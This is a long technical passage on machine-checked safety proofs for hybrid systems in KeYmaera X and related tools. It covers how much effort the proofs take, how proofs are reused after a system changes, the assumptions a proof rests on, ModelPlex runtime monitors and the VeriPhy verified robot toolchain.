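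Proving that the robot can reach its goal took further specification work. An obstacle that stops in the middle of an intersection could block the robot forever, so the claim that the robot can cross is false without some limit on the obstacle's behaviour. Mitsch and colleagues assumed that the obstacle always moves at some minimum speed. They describe claims about reaching a goal as usually much harder than safety claims, because the modeller has to find every condition that the robot needs to get there.

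KeYmaera did 85% of the proof steps automatically. People supplied the invariants, which the authors call crucial, and most of the other manual steps were simple arithmetic.

The same paper appears to have an error in a part that the prover did not check. One table lists minimum distances from moving obstacles, but its five values are the same as those for stationary obstacles. At 1 m/s, the robot described above needs 1.70 m according to the proved formula, but the table lists 0.61 m. An engineer who used the table instead of the formula would build an unsafe robot, even though the proof is correct.

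### Counting the manual steps

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) compares several ways of proving the same theorem about a related robot model. Either a person or the prover divided the proof into cases. A person then finished the arithmetic in each case, either alone or with a filter, a program that looks for the assumptions a problem needs. Many of the manual steps hid assumptions that the solver didn't need.

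| Who divides the proof | Who finishes the arithmetic | All steps | Manual steps | Steps that hide assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, with extra tuning | Person | 868 | 139 | 84 |
| Person | Person | 935 | 202 | 148 |
| Person | Person and filter | 980 | 108 | 54 |
| Prover | Person | 1,193 | 440 | 356 |
| Prover | Person and filter | 1,230 | 139 | 55 |

The researchers also let KeYmaera finish the arithmetic without any help, and gave up after more than two hours in both cases.

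The number of manual steps varies by a factor of four, although the theorem is always the same. It is only weakly related to proof length, since the longest proof needed far fewer manual steps than the second longest. Running time is also a poor measure of human work, because all five finished proofs ran in 35 to 47 seconds.

In the proof with 440 manual steps, 356 hid assumptions. The filter automated most of this tedious work. In the last version of the proof, it solved 28 of the 32 arithmetic problems it received, and the four it failed on were the really difficult ones.

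How someone writes the model also affects how much work the proof takes. A second experiment compared five models of a robot on a straight track, all allowing the same behaviour. In one of them, the robot's starting direction *o* was "1 or −1", and the proof needed 44 manual steps. Replacing this with *o*² = 1, which has the same meaning, reduced the number to 22. The "or" makes the prover consider two cases and prove much of the theorem twice. A robotics engineer who didn't know the proof rules would have no reason to prefer the equation.

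Mitsch and colleagues call finding the invariant the most important manual step, but in a count of steps it adds no more to the total than hiding a single assumption.

### Person-years for an operating-system kernel

The best-known effort figures for a large machine-checked proof come from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof involves no physics. This kind of kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware, and is unrelated to a prover's kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle/HOL to prove that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires.

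Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as the software, or five times if the tools and libraries are excluded. The whole proof was about 200,000 lines long. Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, after testing had found 16.

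In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk and colleagues examined about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Staples and colleagues had found in *Productivity for Proof Engineering* (2014) that effort is roughly proportional to the length of the proof. Together, these results suggest that a statement that depends on twice as many definitions takes about four times as much work to prove, which is one reason to split a system into components.

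Applying this rule to trains or robots would be risky. The lemmas in these projects are about software and contain no differential equations, and many have long proofs simply because there are many cases. In the train study, changing the controller raised the number of interactions from 0 to 16 but barely changed the number of variables. For hybrid systems, the kind of motion probably affects the human work more than the size of the statement does.

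### Why the figures are hard to compare

All the hybrid-system figures above come from experts, and many come from people who built the tools. Platzer is an author of the European and US train studies, the ACAS X papers and the robot papers, and he and Quesel developed KeYmaera. People with this experience know which ways of writing a model will cause trouble later. An engineering team new to the prover would need more time, perhaps several times as much, but none of these studies measured the difference.

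The published figures for effort also come mostly from proofs that succeeded, because a team that spends a year on a model and never finds the invariant usually has no paper to write. A company deciding whether to start a proof also needs to know how often such projects fail, and there is no good estimate of this for hybrid systems.

The units also differ. A single step in KeYmaera can cover much more reasoning than one in KeYmaera X, which builds its proofs from much simpler axioms. According to Mitsch, Sogokon and colleagues, one rule in the older prover, such as the one for solving a differential equation, can correspond to thousands of axiom uses in the newer one. Isabelle users count lines instead. A model of a lunar lander with its specification and proof took 327 lines, and a roller coaster took 1,141. But the lander proof relied on an outside program to find an invariant, so its line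 count leaves out much of the reasoning. Nobody can convert these step and line counts into person-years, the unit used for seL4.

A better study would record working hours from the first day of a project, include failed attempts, and use engineers who did not help build the prover. It would also record the hours spent on modelling, specification and proof separately.

### Which part of the work dominated?

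In the European train study, specification was probably the hard part. Once Platzer and Quesel had the right conditions, KeYmaera proved the main safety theorem by itself. But for the realistic speed controller, the proof also needed substantial human help.

For ACAS X, most of the difficulty seems to have been in modelling. The researchers had to model an existing design accurately enough for a proof, while keeping the model simple enough for a prover to handle, and then compare it with the actual table of advice. Modelling is also harder for the US trains, because someone has to find a bound on the track forces that is both safe and useful.

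In the robot studies, arithmetic accounted for most of the manual steps. It may not have taken most of the time, because an arithmetic step such as hiding an assumption takes a few seconds, while finding an invariant can take days. Better tools have also reduced the arithmetic work the most.

seL4 is the only one of these projects whose recorded hours show that proving took the most work. Comparing it with trains and aircraft is a little unfair, however, because the seL4 team could take its C code as given, while anyone who models a train must first decide how its brakes behave.

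## How much of a proof survives a change to the system?

Engineers keep changing their systems by fitting new brakes, replacing sensors or rewriting controllers. The ACAS X developers changed theirs while Jeannin and colleagues were verifying it. If every change meant starting the proof again, it would be out of date soon after it was finished. How much of a proof engineers can keep depends on the change and on how the proof was written.

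### Symbols instead of numbers

The proof about the braking car uses symbols such as *b* and *ε* instead of numbers, so it still holds if the car gets weaker brakes, with *b* = 4 m/s² instead of 5. An engineer only has to put the new value into the guard. At 20 m/s, the car may then accelerate only if it is at least 53.0 m from the obstacle, up from 42.8 m. With the old brakes but a slower computer (*ε* = 0.2 s), the distance would be 45.7 m.

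A symbol can represent only the changes that the model allows. In this model *b* stays constant during a drive, so the proof doesn't cover brakes that fade as they heat up.

Sharing one symbol between two machines is riskier. In *A Benchmark for Component-based Hybrid Systems Safety Verification*, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues describe a cruise control that keeps a follower car behind a leader car, and they use one symbol, *B*, for the braking of both. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, *B* is 5 m/s², and *A* and *ε* have their original values. The follower may then accelerate with a gap of only 3 m, because the leader also needs 40 m to stop. If the leader gets better brakes, at 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 m, and the follower, which may need almost 43 m, runs into it. The proof holds for every positive value of *B*, but it doesn't cover this pair of cars because it assumes that both have the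 same braking.

### Lemmas and placeholders

KeYmaera X can use a finished proof as a lemma wherever its conclusion matches an open goal symbol for symbol. Exact matches are rare because two models usually contain different formulas even where the reasoning is the same. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (Mitsch, 2021) explains how the prover overcomes this with uniform substitution, which replaces a name such as *S*(*x*) with a specific formula throughout a proof. Someone who proves a lemma about an unspecified property *S*(*x*) can therefore reuse it for many specific properties. The kernel carries out the substitution, so this reuse doesn't enlarge the trusted base.

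People can also start a proof before they know the invariant. In one of Mitsch's examples, *x* starts at 2, each round of a loop halves its distance to 1, and the goal is to show that *x* never falls below −1. The user writes *J*(*x*) as a placeholder for the invariant and continues the proof until only three conditions on *J* remain: it holds for *x* = 2, each round preserves it, and it implies *x* ≥ −1. The formula *x* ≥ 1 meets all three. If someone later tightens the goal to *x* ≥ 0, the invariant still works, and only the third condition needs checking again.

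Placeholders also help with forgotten assumptions. If a program divides by *y*², the proof needs *y* ≠ 0, and people often notice this late. If the model's starting conditions include a placeholder, the user can then fill in *y* ≠ 0 and keep all the earlier proof steps. This only works for facts about quantities that the loop doesn't change.

### What the proof file contains

Some proof scripts break more easily than others when the model changes. The 2026 competition report by Mitsch and colleagues prints two scripts for the same small model of a car. One is the single word `auto`. The other lists the main steps and, for nearly every step, quotes the whole formula it applies to, including the car's maximum acceleration of 5. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, those formulas no longer appear in the proof, and the steps that quote them have nothing to apply to. The one-word script still works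 as long as the automation still finds a proof. The user keeps the invariant in either case, because it is in the model file.

HHLPy stores proof information beside the statement it belongs to. Each invariant is followed by its proof rule, and each assertion by the name of the solver, Z3 or Wolfram Engine, that handles the resulting arithmetic. When one assertion produces several arithmetic problems, labels distinguish them. A user who edits one line can therefore keep the proof information beside the others, although the developers promise this only for slight changes.

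Sphinx, an older toolset that Mitsch and colleagues built for teams working on a proof together, stores a strategy with each arithmetic proof. After a change to the model, the team can replay the strategy to check whether it still proves the arithmetic.

### When the prover changes

Scripts can also stop working when the system stays the same. The change to KeYmaera X's command line cut the number of nonlinear models proved with hints from 96 to 56, although the models and the mathematics had not changed. Many of the hints had probably been failing before, but this went unnoticed because full automation took over. Full automation alone proved 85 of the models in 2026, so KeYmaera X could prove at least 29 of them without a hint but not with one.

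None of the theorems from 2025 became false. A script is a set of instructions for finding a proof again, and whether it works can depend on the versions of the prover and solver and on the time limit, which was 60 seconds here. Anyone who puts a proof into a safety case should record all three and rerun the script after every update. This failure should be easy to repair, since the developers know the cause.

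### Proving components separately

With component contracts, an engineer can replace one part of a large system and keep the proofs about the rest. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers call this approach assume-guarantee reasoning.

The European train study already contained such a contract. Its condition on new movement authorities is both a guarantee about the radio controller's output and an assumption about the train's input, so neither component's proof needs to cover how the other works inside.

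This contract limits how much a value may change between two messages. Other contracts limit how fast it may change. For an obstacle with top speed *S*, for example, such a contract limits the change in position to *S* times the elapsed time. The robot's proof needs no other information about how the obstacle moves. A simpler contract could confine the obstacle to a fixed region, but then the robot could never enter that region.

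Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) warn that results about components do not always carry over to the whole system. In later work, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, proved that they do carry over under these conditions:

- The components share no variables except constants and a common clock, which they can read but not change.
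- Each output feeds at most one input, and no component feeds itself.
- Each input assumption concerns only its own input and is possible to satisfy.
- The sender's guarantee implies the receiver's assumption, after allowing for any error that the connection adds.
- Connected inputs and outputs agree at the start, up to that error.

The fourth condition can fail after a seemingly harmless change. Suppose engineers replace the robot's perfect position sensor with one that has an error of up to *Λ*. One measurement may be too low and the next too high, so the obstacle can seem to move 2*Λ* further than it did. With an obstacle speed of 1 m/s, a control cycle of 0.05 s and an error of 0.1 m, the measured position can jump by 0.25 m instead of 0.05 m. The old contracts are then no longer compatible. Müller and colleagues weaken the robot's input assumption, which requires changing its controller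 and proving the robot safe again. The proof about the obstacle remains valid.

Similar conditions apply to proofs that a system settles down. These proofs often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles energy and keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Take two components with *x*′ = −*x* + *ky* and *y*′ = −*y* + *kx*, where *k* ≥ 0 measures how strongly they affect each other. If *k* = 0, both settle at zero, and *x*² and *y*² are their Lyapunov functions. When the components are connected, *x*² + *y*² falls at the rate 2*x*² + 2*y*² − 4*kxy*, which is positive away from zero whenever *k* < 1. The sum is therefore a Lyapunov function for the whole system, but only if the connection is weak enough. If *k* > 1 and both components start at the same positive value, they grow without bound.

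### What the component benchmark found

Müller and colleagues compared component proofs with monolithic proofs, which treat the whole system at once, on the three case studies from their benchmark:

| System | Time, components | Time, monolithic | Manual steps, components | Manual steps, monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and radio controller | 914 s | 15,306 s | 0 | 0 |
| Robot and moving obstacle | 718 s | 902 s | 31 | 96 |
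| Two cars with cruise control | 753 s | 568 s | 50 | 131 |

The component times include proving that the parts fit together. (For the train, the paper prints a total of 873 s, but the three parts it lists add up to 914 s.)

In proofs that needed human help, splitting the system removed about two thirds of the manual steps. The effect on computing time varied more. The train proof became about 17 times faster, largely because the prover no longer had to consider every combination of the radio controller program's two branches and the train program's four, which makes at least eight combinations in a monolithic proof. The cruise control proof became slower. Its model was already small, and the contracts added variables, such as the start time of each control cycle.

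The benchmark doesn't measure reuse directly, since nobody replaced a component and timed the proof repair. But the times for the parts suggest how long a replacement would take to verify. If engineers wrote a new radio controller of similar complexity that satisfied the old contract, KeYmaera X would need about 127 s to prove it and 179 s to combine it with the train. It wouldn't have to repeat the train's own 608 s proof. If a new kind of obstacle had the same speed limit, all 31 manual steps for the robot would remain valid.

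Müller and colleagues started from existing models that were easy to split. They say it is still an open question whether people find it easier to design a system from components in the first place. Someone has to choose the contracts, and a badly chosen contract could be too strict for the next version of a component.

They implemented their theorem as a tactic, which builds an ordinary proof for each new combination and has the kernel check it. Adding the theorem to the kernel as a new rule would have been faster to run, but users would then have had to trust a complicated check of all the conditions. In the three case studies, running the tactic took between 132 and 267 seconds and needed no human help.

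### Proving only the difference

When a change affects the inside of a component, or the system does not divide easily into components, refinement can connect the new version to the old one. A program *α* refines a program *β* if *β* can reach every state that *α* can reach. Loos and Platzer's *Differential Refinement Logic* extends dL with formulas of the form *α* ≤ *β*, which state that *α* refines *β*. Once you have proved *α* ≤ *β*, every safety claim about *β* also holds for *α*.

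For example, the braking car's software is allowed to accelerate whenever the guard holds. A new version that follows the same rule but never accelerates in rain refines the old one, so it is safe too. Claims that the car can reach a destination transfer from the new version to the old, but not from the old to the new, because the new version might never arrive if it rains all day.

*Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning*, by Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, sorts changes by how much proof they need. In earlier projects on cars and robots, researchers had proved everything again after each change to the model. Changes that only rearrange a program, such as merging identical code at the ends of different branches, don't affect which states the program can reach, so they need no new proof. Changes in behaviour need a new proof, but it can often assume the old result and deal only with the new part.

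Suppose the braking car gets a third option, coasting, with *a* := 0 under the same guard as accelerating. This adds behaviour, so the new car doesn't refine the old one. But braking and accelerating still preserve the invariant, so only the coasting branch needs a new proof. While the car coasts, its reserve shrinks by the distance it travels, which is at most *εv* in one cycle. The guard leaves a reserve of at least (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*), which is at least *εv*. At 20 m/s, the car uses up 2 m of a reserve of at least 2.8 m. If the original model had allowed any acceleration between −*b* and *A*, it would already have covered coasting.

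Researchers working on proof repair are trying to automate this kind of patching. A repair tool takes the old proof and the changed definitions and tries to adapt the steps that no longer work. Most of this research concerns ordinary software and mathematics in general-purpose provers. For a hybrid system, a tool could probably fix renamed variables and reordered cases, but if the old invariant has become false, it would have to find a new one.

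### Refactoring in KeYmaera X

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, implemented refactoring by refinement in KeYmaera X. One of their examples starts from the easily proved but impractical car model in which the physics pauses at the last safe braking point. They turn it into a model with a realistic control cycle in four steps:

1. Remove the part of the model that describes motion beyond the braking point.
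2. Add a clock.
3. Tighten the guard so that it allows for the delay between decisions.
4. Replace the perfect sensor with a limit on the clock.

The first two steps need no new argument about the car. For the third, the user proves that the new guard implies the old one. The fourth takes the most work, because the user must show that the car cannot pass the braking point within one cycle of a decision. An engineer can therefore look for the invariant in the easier model and add the delay afterwards.

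Their other main example is ACAS X, for which Jeannin and colleagues had described the safe region with two formulas. One was convenient for the proof, and the other was longer, but an aircraft's computer could evaluate it quickly. The formulas are equivalent only under the model's assumptions, so Jeannin and colleagues could not simply swap them. They transferred the result to the second formula by hand, using over 200 tactics. Prebet and Platzer needed 16, because their method lets the user rely on assumptions that hold where the change is made.

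Even adding a variable that nothing else uses can spoil a model. Prebet and Platzer give the example of a program that tests whether a new variable is 0 and then sets it to 1. Inside a loop, the test succeeds in the first round and fails in the second, and dL discards every run that fails a test. With this code added, the model of the braking car would describe a car that makes only one decision. A prover could still prove it safe, but the proof would not cover the rest of the drive. Assigning a value to the new variable without testing it is harmless.

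The method cannot directly justify a change that adds behaviour, such as coasting. Prebet and Platzer suggest separating the new behaviour from the old and proving it safe by itself, but they leave integrating such changes into their method to later work.

### Changes that force a new proof

The number of lines an engineer edits is a poor guide to how much of the proof is lost. Merging duplicated code may change half the file without invalidating any of the proof. Changes that make the invariant false or too weak require the most new work, because finding the invariant was often the hardest part of the original proof.

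If the obstacle ahead of the braking car can move, the old invariant only shows that the car can stop before the obstacle's present position. The proof then needs a new invariant that includes the obstacle's speed, as in the robot study. A stricter requirement can also call for a new invariant, even if the machine hasn't changed. A robot that stops before every collision may still leave an approaching person too little room to stop, so a proof of passive safety doesn't establish passive friendly safety. Allowing the system to start in more states can also break a proof if the invariant doesn't hold in the new ones.

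A change in the physics sometimes leaves a choice between a new proof and worse performance. On level track, a train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² from 40 m/s stops in 1,600 m. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking rate to about 0.4 m/s², and the train needs about 2,000 m. The operator could keep the old proof by using the lower rate everywhere, but trains on level track would have to start braking 400 m earlier than necessary. To use the actual slope at each point, someone has to work out a new stopping condition and prove it.

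A change to the system does not affect the proof unless someone updates the model. If a garage fits weaker brake pads and the model still has *b* = 5, KeYmaera X will still accept the old proof file, but the theorem will be about a car with better brakes than the real one.

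## What does a proof assume, and who checks the assumptions?

Rain can reduce a car's braking just as weaker brake pads can. Suppose the software assumes a braking deceleration of *b* = 5 m/s², but on a wet road the brakes provide only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the guard still lets the car accelerate when it is 42.8 m from the obstacle. One control cycle later, the car is 40.8 m away, travelling at 20.2 m/s, and needs 51.0 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (over 30 km/h).

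With the true value in the guard, the car could have accelerated only from about 53.0 m. The theorem is still correct, and it even covers cars with *b* = 4, but it doesn't apply to this car. It uses one symbol for the braking rate in both the physics and the guard, and on the wet road these are two different numbers.

### Where the assumptions sit

Some assumptions are written in the theorem. For the braking car, these include *b* > 0, the starting conditions, and the time limit *t* ≤ *ε* on each control cycle. People must state such conditions to complete the proof, because the claim is false without them. Without *b* > 0, for example, *b* could be 0. The starting condition *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) would then only require the car to stand still, so it would allow a car parked beyond *m*, and the proof attempt would fail.

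A designer can learn from the assumptions a proof needs. Platzer gives the example of a car that chooses one of two accelerations, *A* or −*b*, and then drives for any length of time without choosing again. Its safety theorem needs *A* < 0 as well as *b* > 0, so both choices must brake the car.

However, a prover doesn't flag assumptions that are too strong. If the starting conditions contradict each other, no car satisfies them, so every safety claim about the model is trivially true. A contradiction like "*b* > 0 and *b* < 0" is obvious, but a model with a dozen parameters could contain limits that no real machine can meet together. A simple precaution is to check that the measurements of at least one real machine satisfy all the conditions.

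Other assumptions are built into the model and never appear as conditions. The braking car's guard uses the true position *x*, so the model assumes a perfect sensor. It also assumes that a new acceleration takes effect immediately, that the computer calculates with exact real numbers, and that the obstacle stays where it is. The prover has nothing to compare these assumptions with, so the proof succeeds without warning. Yet if the sensor places the obstacle 1 m too far away, the car can hit it at about 3.2 m/s, even with perfect brakes.

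Engineers can move such an assumption into the theorem by giving it a limit. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, do this for a water tank that must not rise above a level *m*. At least once every *ε* seconds, a controller measures the level *x* and chooses the flow *f* into the tank, where a negative flow drains it. If everything is exact, the limit on the flow is:

```
f ≤ (m − x)/ε
```

They then allow the measured level *x*ₛ to be wrong by up to *u*, the clock to run slow by up to a fraction *c*, and the real flow to be up to *d* times the chosen one. The limit becomes:

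```
f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε)
```

Suppose the tank is at level 0.5 out of 1 and *ε* is 2 seconds. The first formula allows an inflow of 0.25. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.05, the clock may be 10% slow, and the flow may be 10% too high, the second formula allows only 0.18. The tank fills more slowly, but the theorem now states the error limits, so a reader can see and question them.

Bohrer and Platzer (2021), in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat disturbances as moves by an opponent, who can disrupt the controller's timing and the vehicle's motion within fixed limits. The proof must provide a strategy that is safe against every allowed move. It therefore covers malicious interference as well as bad luck, but someone still has to justify the limits.

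An assumption about other people's behaviour can be in the model or in the theorem. The braking car's model has no way for the obstacle to move, while the ground robot's theorem states a top speed for obstacles. A person who runs faster than that speed breaks both assumptions, but the safety case can at least quote a number for the second.

The remaining assumptions are in the trusted base, which includes the kernel, the outside arithmetic solvers, the compiler and the hardware. According to Mitsch, the kernel of KeYmaera X accepts a statement about real numbers as proved once a solver has confirmed it. If the solver confirms a false inequality, the kernel uses it like an axiom. Mitsch and colleagues report that a verified alternative to these solvers was still under development in 2026.

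For the braking car, the assumptions sort as follows:

| Assumption | Where it is | Does the prover demand it? | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes work at all (*b* > 0) | Theorem | Yes | Brake test |
| The software decides every *ε* seconds | Theorem | Yes | Timing tests, runtime monitor |
| The brakes reach 5 m/s² today | Number in the guard | No | Brake test, runtime monitor during braking |
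| The position reading is exact | Model | No | Calibration against a second sensor |
| The obstacle stays still | Model | No | Repeated measurements of the obstacle |
| The solver's answers are correct | Trusted base | No | A second solver, or one that produces proofs |
| The compiler and processor work | Trusted base | No | Verified compiler, hardware tests |

### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

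No proof made in an office can establish that the road is dry today, so something has to check the assumptions while the machine runs. ModelPlex is a method for deriving runtime monitors from a verified model. For the water tank, Mitsch and Platzer start from a hybrid program that is essentially this one:

```
valves  =  f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
water   =  t := 0; {t' = 1, x' = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}
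tank    =  (valves; water)*
```

The command `f := *` sets *f* to an arbitrary number, which the test then restricts.

A monitor that checks the safety condition, 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*, would raise the alarm only after the tank had overflowed. An alarm based on the invariant may also come too late, because the controller is proved safe only while the invariant holds and is not guaranteed to recover once it fails.

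Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model can explain what the system has just done. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take two consecutive samples of the system, and write *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ for the values in the later one. The dL formula ⟨tank⟩(*x* = *x*⁺ ∧ *f* = *f*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺) means that at least one run of the model leads from the earlier sample to the later one. This would be a perfect monitor, but it contains a loop and a differential equation, so a controller could not evaluate it quickly enough.
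2. Ask KeYmaera X to prove this formula anyway. A tactic replaces the loop with a single round, turns the test into a condition, replaces the differential equation with its solution and removes the quantifiers.
3. Collect what is left. The proof can't succeed, because the model can't explain every imaginable pair of samples. The arithmetic conditions that remain unproved are the monitor.

For the tank, the result is:

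```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ ≥ 0
```

The check requires that the model allows the chosen flow, the level has changed by flow times time, the controller has run on schedule, and the level isn't negative. KeYmaera X derived these conditions by proof steps, so they provably imply the formula in the first step. Together with the original safety proof, this guarantees that if the real tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive samples passes the check, the level is safe at every sample.

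Deriving the conditions by hand is risky even for such a small model. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the command *t* := 0 makes it tempting to check for *t*⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock keeps running after the reset.

Evaluating a monitor takes little computation. The computer only puts measured numbers into a formula, in time proportional to the formula's length. The monitors that KeYmaera X derived for controllers of a tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed limit system contained between 12 and 163 operators. Deriving each one took at most 23.4 seconds with the faster of two methods.

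### What happens in each control cycle

ModelPlex can produce three monitors, which run at different points in the cycle:

1. The system reads its sensors. The model monitor compares the new sample with the previous one, as described above.
2. The controller proposes an action. The controller monitor checks whether the verified model allows this action in the current state.
3. Before the action takes effect, the prediction monitor checks whether the invariant would hold until the next cycle, even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

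If any check fails, a fallback takes over. If the second or third check fails, the system discards the proposed action before it can do harm. The controller can therefore be unverified code. Simplex, an older design, also switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one, but Platzer notes that ModelPlex monitors are proved correct and also check the physics.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a faulty controller and an unexpected inflow. The controller ran every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds it commanded an unsafe flow, which the controller monitor rejected, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, water entered 0.05 units per second faster than the controller had commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was fine, but the model monitor detected it at the next sample. The tank did not overflow, but only because the disturbance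 was small enough for the fallback to work in time.

A monitor derived from an exact model would raise the alarm almost constantly, because no real sensor reading satisfies *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ exactly. A monitor derived from the model with error limits accepts a reading if some disturbance within those limits could explain it. If that monitor still raises frequent alarms, the model needs revising. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

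### What the fallback must guarantee

The fallback has to keep the system safe starting from any state that satisfies the invariant. For the car, the natural fallback is to brake. The designer already proved that braking is safe, but that proof also assumed *b* = 5.

On the wet road, for example, the car's motion fits the model while it accelerates, so the model monitor raises no alarm. The car then brakes, and after the first cycle its speed has fallen to 19.8 m/s instead of 19.7. The monitor can detect this difference if its error limits are tight enough, but the car is now 38.8 m from the obstacle and needs 49.0 m to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, less than 3 seconds after the alarm.

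The monitor would have been useful if the car had braked hard earlier on the same road, because the software could then have lowered *b* before the car met an obstacle. Some assumptions are impossible to check until the system relies on them. For those, a deliberate test, such as braking briefly when it starts to rain, may be worth the discomfort.

A prediction monitor doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it only checks one cycle ahead. Suppose the designers allow the acceleration to differ from the model by up to 1 m/s². The monitor then requires 43.2 m instead of 42.8 m before the car may accelerate, since it only ensures that the original invariant holds for the next 0.1 seconds. If the brakes stay weak for the whole stop, the car still hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. The designers have to prove the fallback safe for the weakest brakes the car might have, which again requires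 a guard of 53.0 m.

Every method must set some limit on how far the real physics can differ from the model. Without one, as Mitsch and Platzer explain, no controller can guarantee safety. A monitor can then only trigger the fallback as early as possible, which may not help.

Prediction monitors also have the least practical evidence behind them. In the 2016 evaluation, Mitsch and Platzer derived one only for the water tank. They used the older KeYmaera and did 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand. The new prover could not yet handle the differential inequalities that such monitors need.

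### What the monitors cannot detect

A monitor compares sensor readings with a model, but it can't compare either with the world. If a car's sensor always reports the obstacle as exactly 1 m farther away than it is, the error cancels when the monitor compares one reading with the next, so every check succeeds until the car hits the obstacle. Finding this error takes a second, independent measurement, such as one from a different kind of sensor or a tape measure.

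The monitor also has no information about what happens between samples. A tank sampled every 2 seconds could overflow and drain again between two normal readings. Engineers can rule this out only if they know how fast the level can change.

A monitor doesn't raise an alarm when a quantity outside its model changes. For the tank this is mostly an advantage, since the fallback shouldn't start just because the water has become warmer. But the braking car's monitor also wouldn't raise an alarm if a pedestrian stepped into the road in front of the obstacle, because the model has only one obstacle, at *m*, and the pedestrian doesn't change any of its variables.

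A monitor also inherits the safety condition. If the specification forgot to forbid something dangerous, the monitor will accept it every time.

### From the model to machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula, but a robot runs machine code. A programmer who translates the formula by hand can introduce errors that the proof doesn't cover. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that translates the formula automatically and proves that each stage preserves safety.

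The demonstration uses a small robot that must not drive into obstacles. In the model, the robot is a distance *d* from the obstacle, has a top speed *V*, and waits at most a time *ε* between decisions. If *d* ≥ *εV*, the robot can't reach the obstacle before its next decision, so it may drive at any speed up to *V*. Otherwise it must stop, which the model treats as instantaneous.

The chain has five stages:

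1. **Proof of the model.** An engineer proves the model safe in KeYmaera X.
2. **Sandbox.** VeriPhy generates a program that runs an untrusted controller, checks each of its decisions and substitutes the fallback where necessary. The program also checks the sensor readings against the model. KeYmaera X proves that the whole sandbox is safe.
3. **Second check.** KeYmaera X exports the proof, and a separate checker goes through it again. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that this checker accepts only true dL formulas, provided the arithmetic is right.
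4. **Machine arithmetic.** VeriPhy replaces each real number with a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that this is sound.
5. **Compilation.** VeriPhy writes the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof of correctness, and compiles it for ARM or x64 processors.

For the second stage, Bohrer and colleagues' sandbox for the robot checks only that the controller ran on time and that *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(*ε* − *t*⁺), meaning that the robot can't reach the obstacle in the rest of the cycle. Requiring the distance to change exactly as the differential equation predicts would be overly strict, because the safety proof uses nothing else about the motion.

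The third stage removes a single point of failure, because a false theorem about the robot would now have to pass both the core of KeYmaera X and the core of Isabelle/HOL. The proofs have around 200,000 steps, which would take days to check inside Isabelle/HOL itself. Bohrer and colleagues therefore turned the checker into a standalone program that rechecks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

In the fourth stage, a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if *x* is between 1 and 2 and *y* is between 0 and 1, then *x* + *y* is between 1 and 3, and these bounds alone don't show whether *x* < *x* + *y*. If the controller monitor returns "unknown", the sandbox treats it as a failure and uses the fallback. Rounding can therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily, but it can't make the robot accept an unsafe command.

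After all this, Bohrer and colleagues still list several things that the user has to trust:

- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (the prover behind CakeML), about 12,000 lines together
- definitions that people translated by hand from one prover to the other
- the program that reads in the exported proof
- the arithmetic solver
- the separation in memory between the untrusted controller and the sandbox
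- the drivers for the sensors and motors

The user has to supply six driver functions that connect the proved program to the physical robot. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify these functions, but nobody proves that they meet the specification. The robot's software uses micrometres for distance, so a driver that returned millimetres would make an obstacle seem a thousand times closer, and the robot would not move. The opposite mistake in the speed command could cause a crash.

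The theorem about the machine code also assumes exact sensor readings, although the robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider bounds could in principle account for this error. In their experiments, they instead relied on a margin of about 3 cm that was not part of the proof.

### The robot experiments

Bohrer and colleagues used a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot with two motors and a laser distance sensor. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s (its top speed). One controller stopped in time by itself. Another, deliberately faulty, accelerated to top speed near the obstacle.

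The sandbox did not interfere with the correct controller. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

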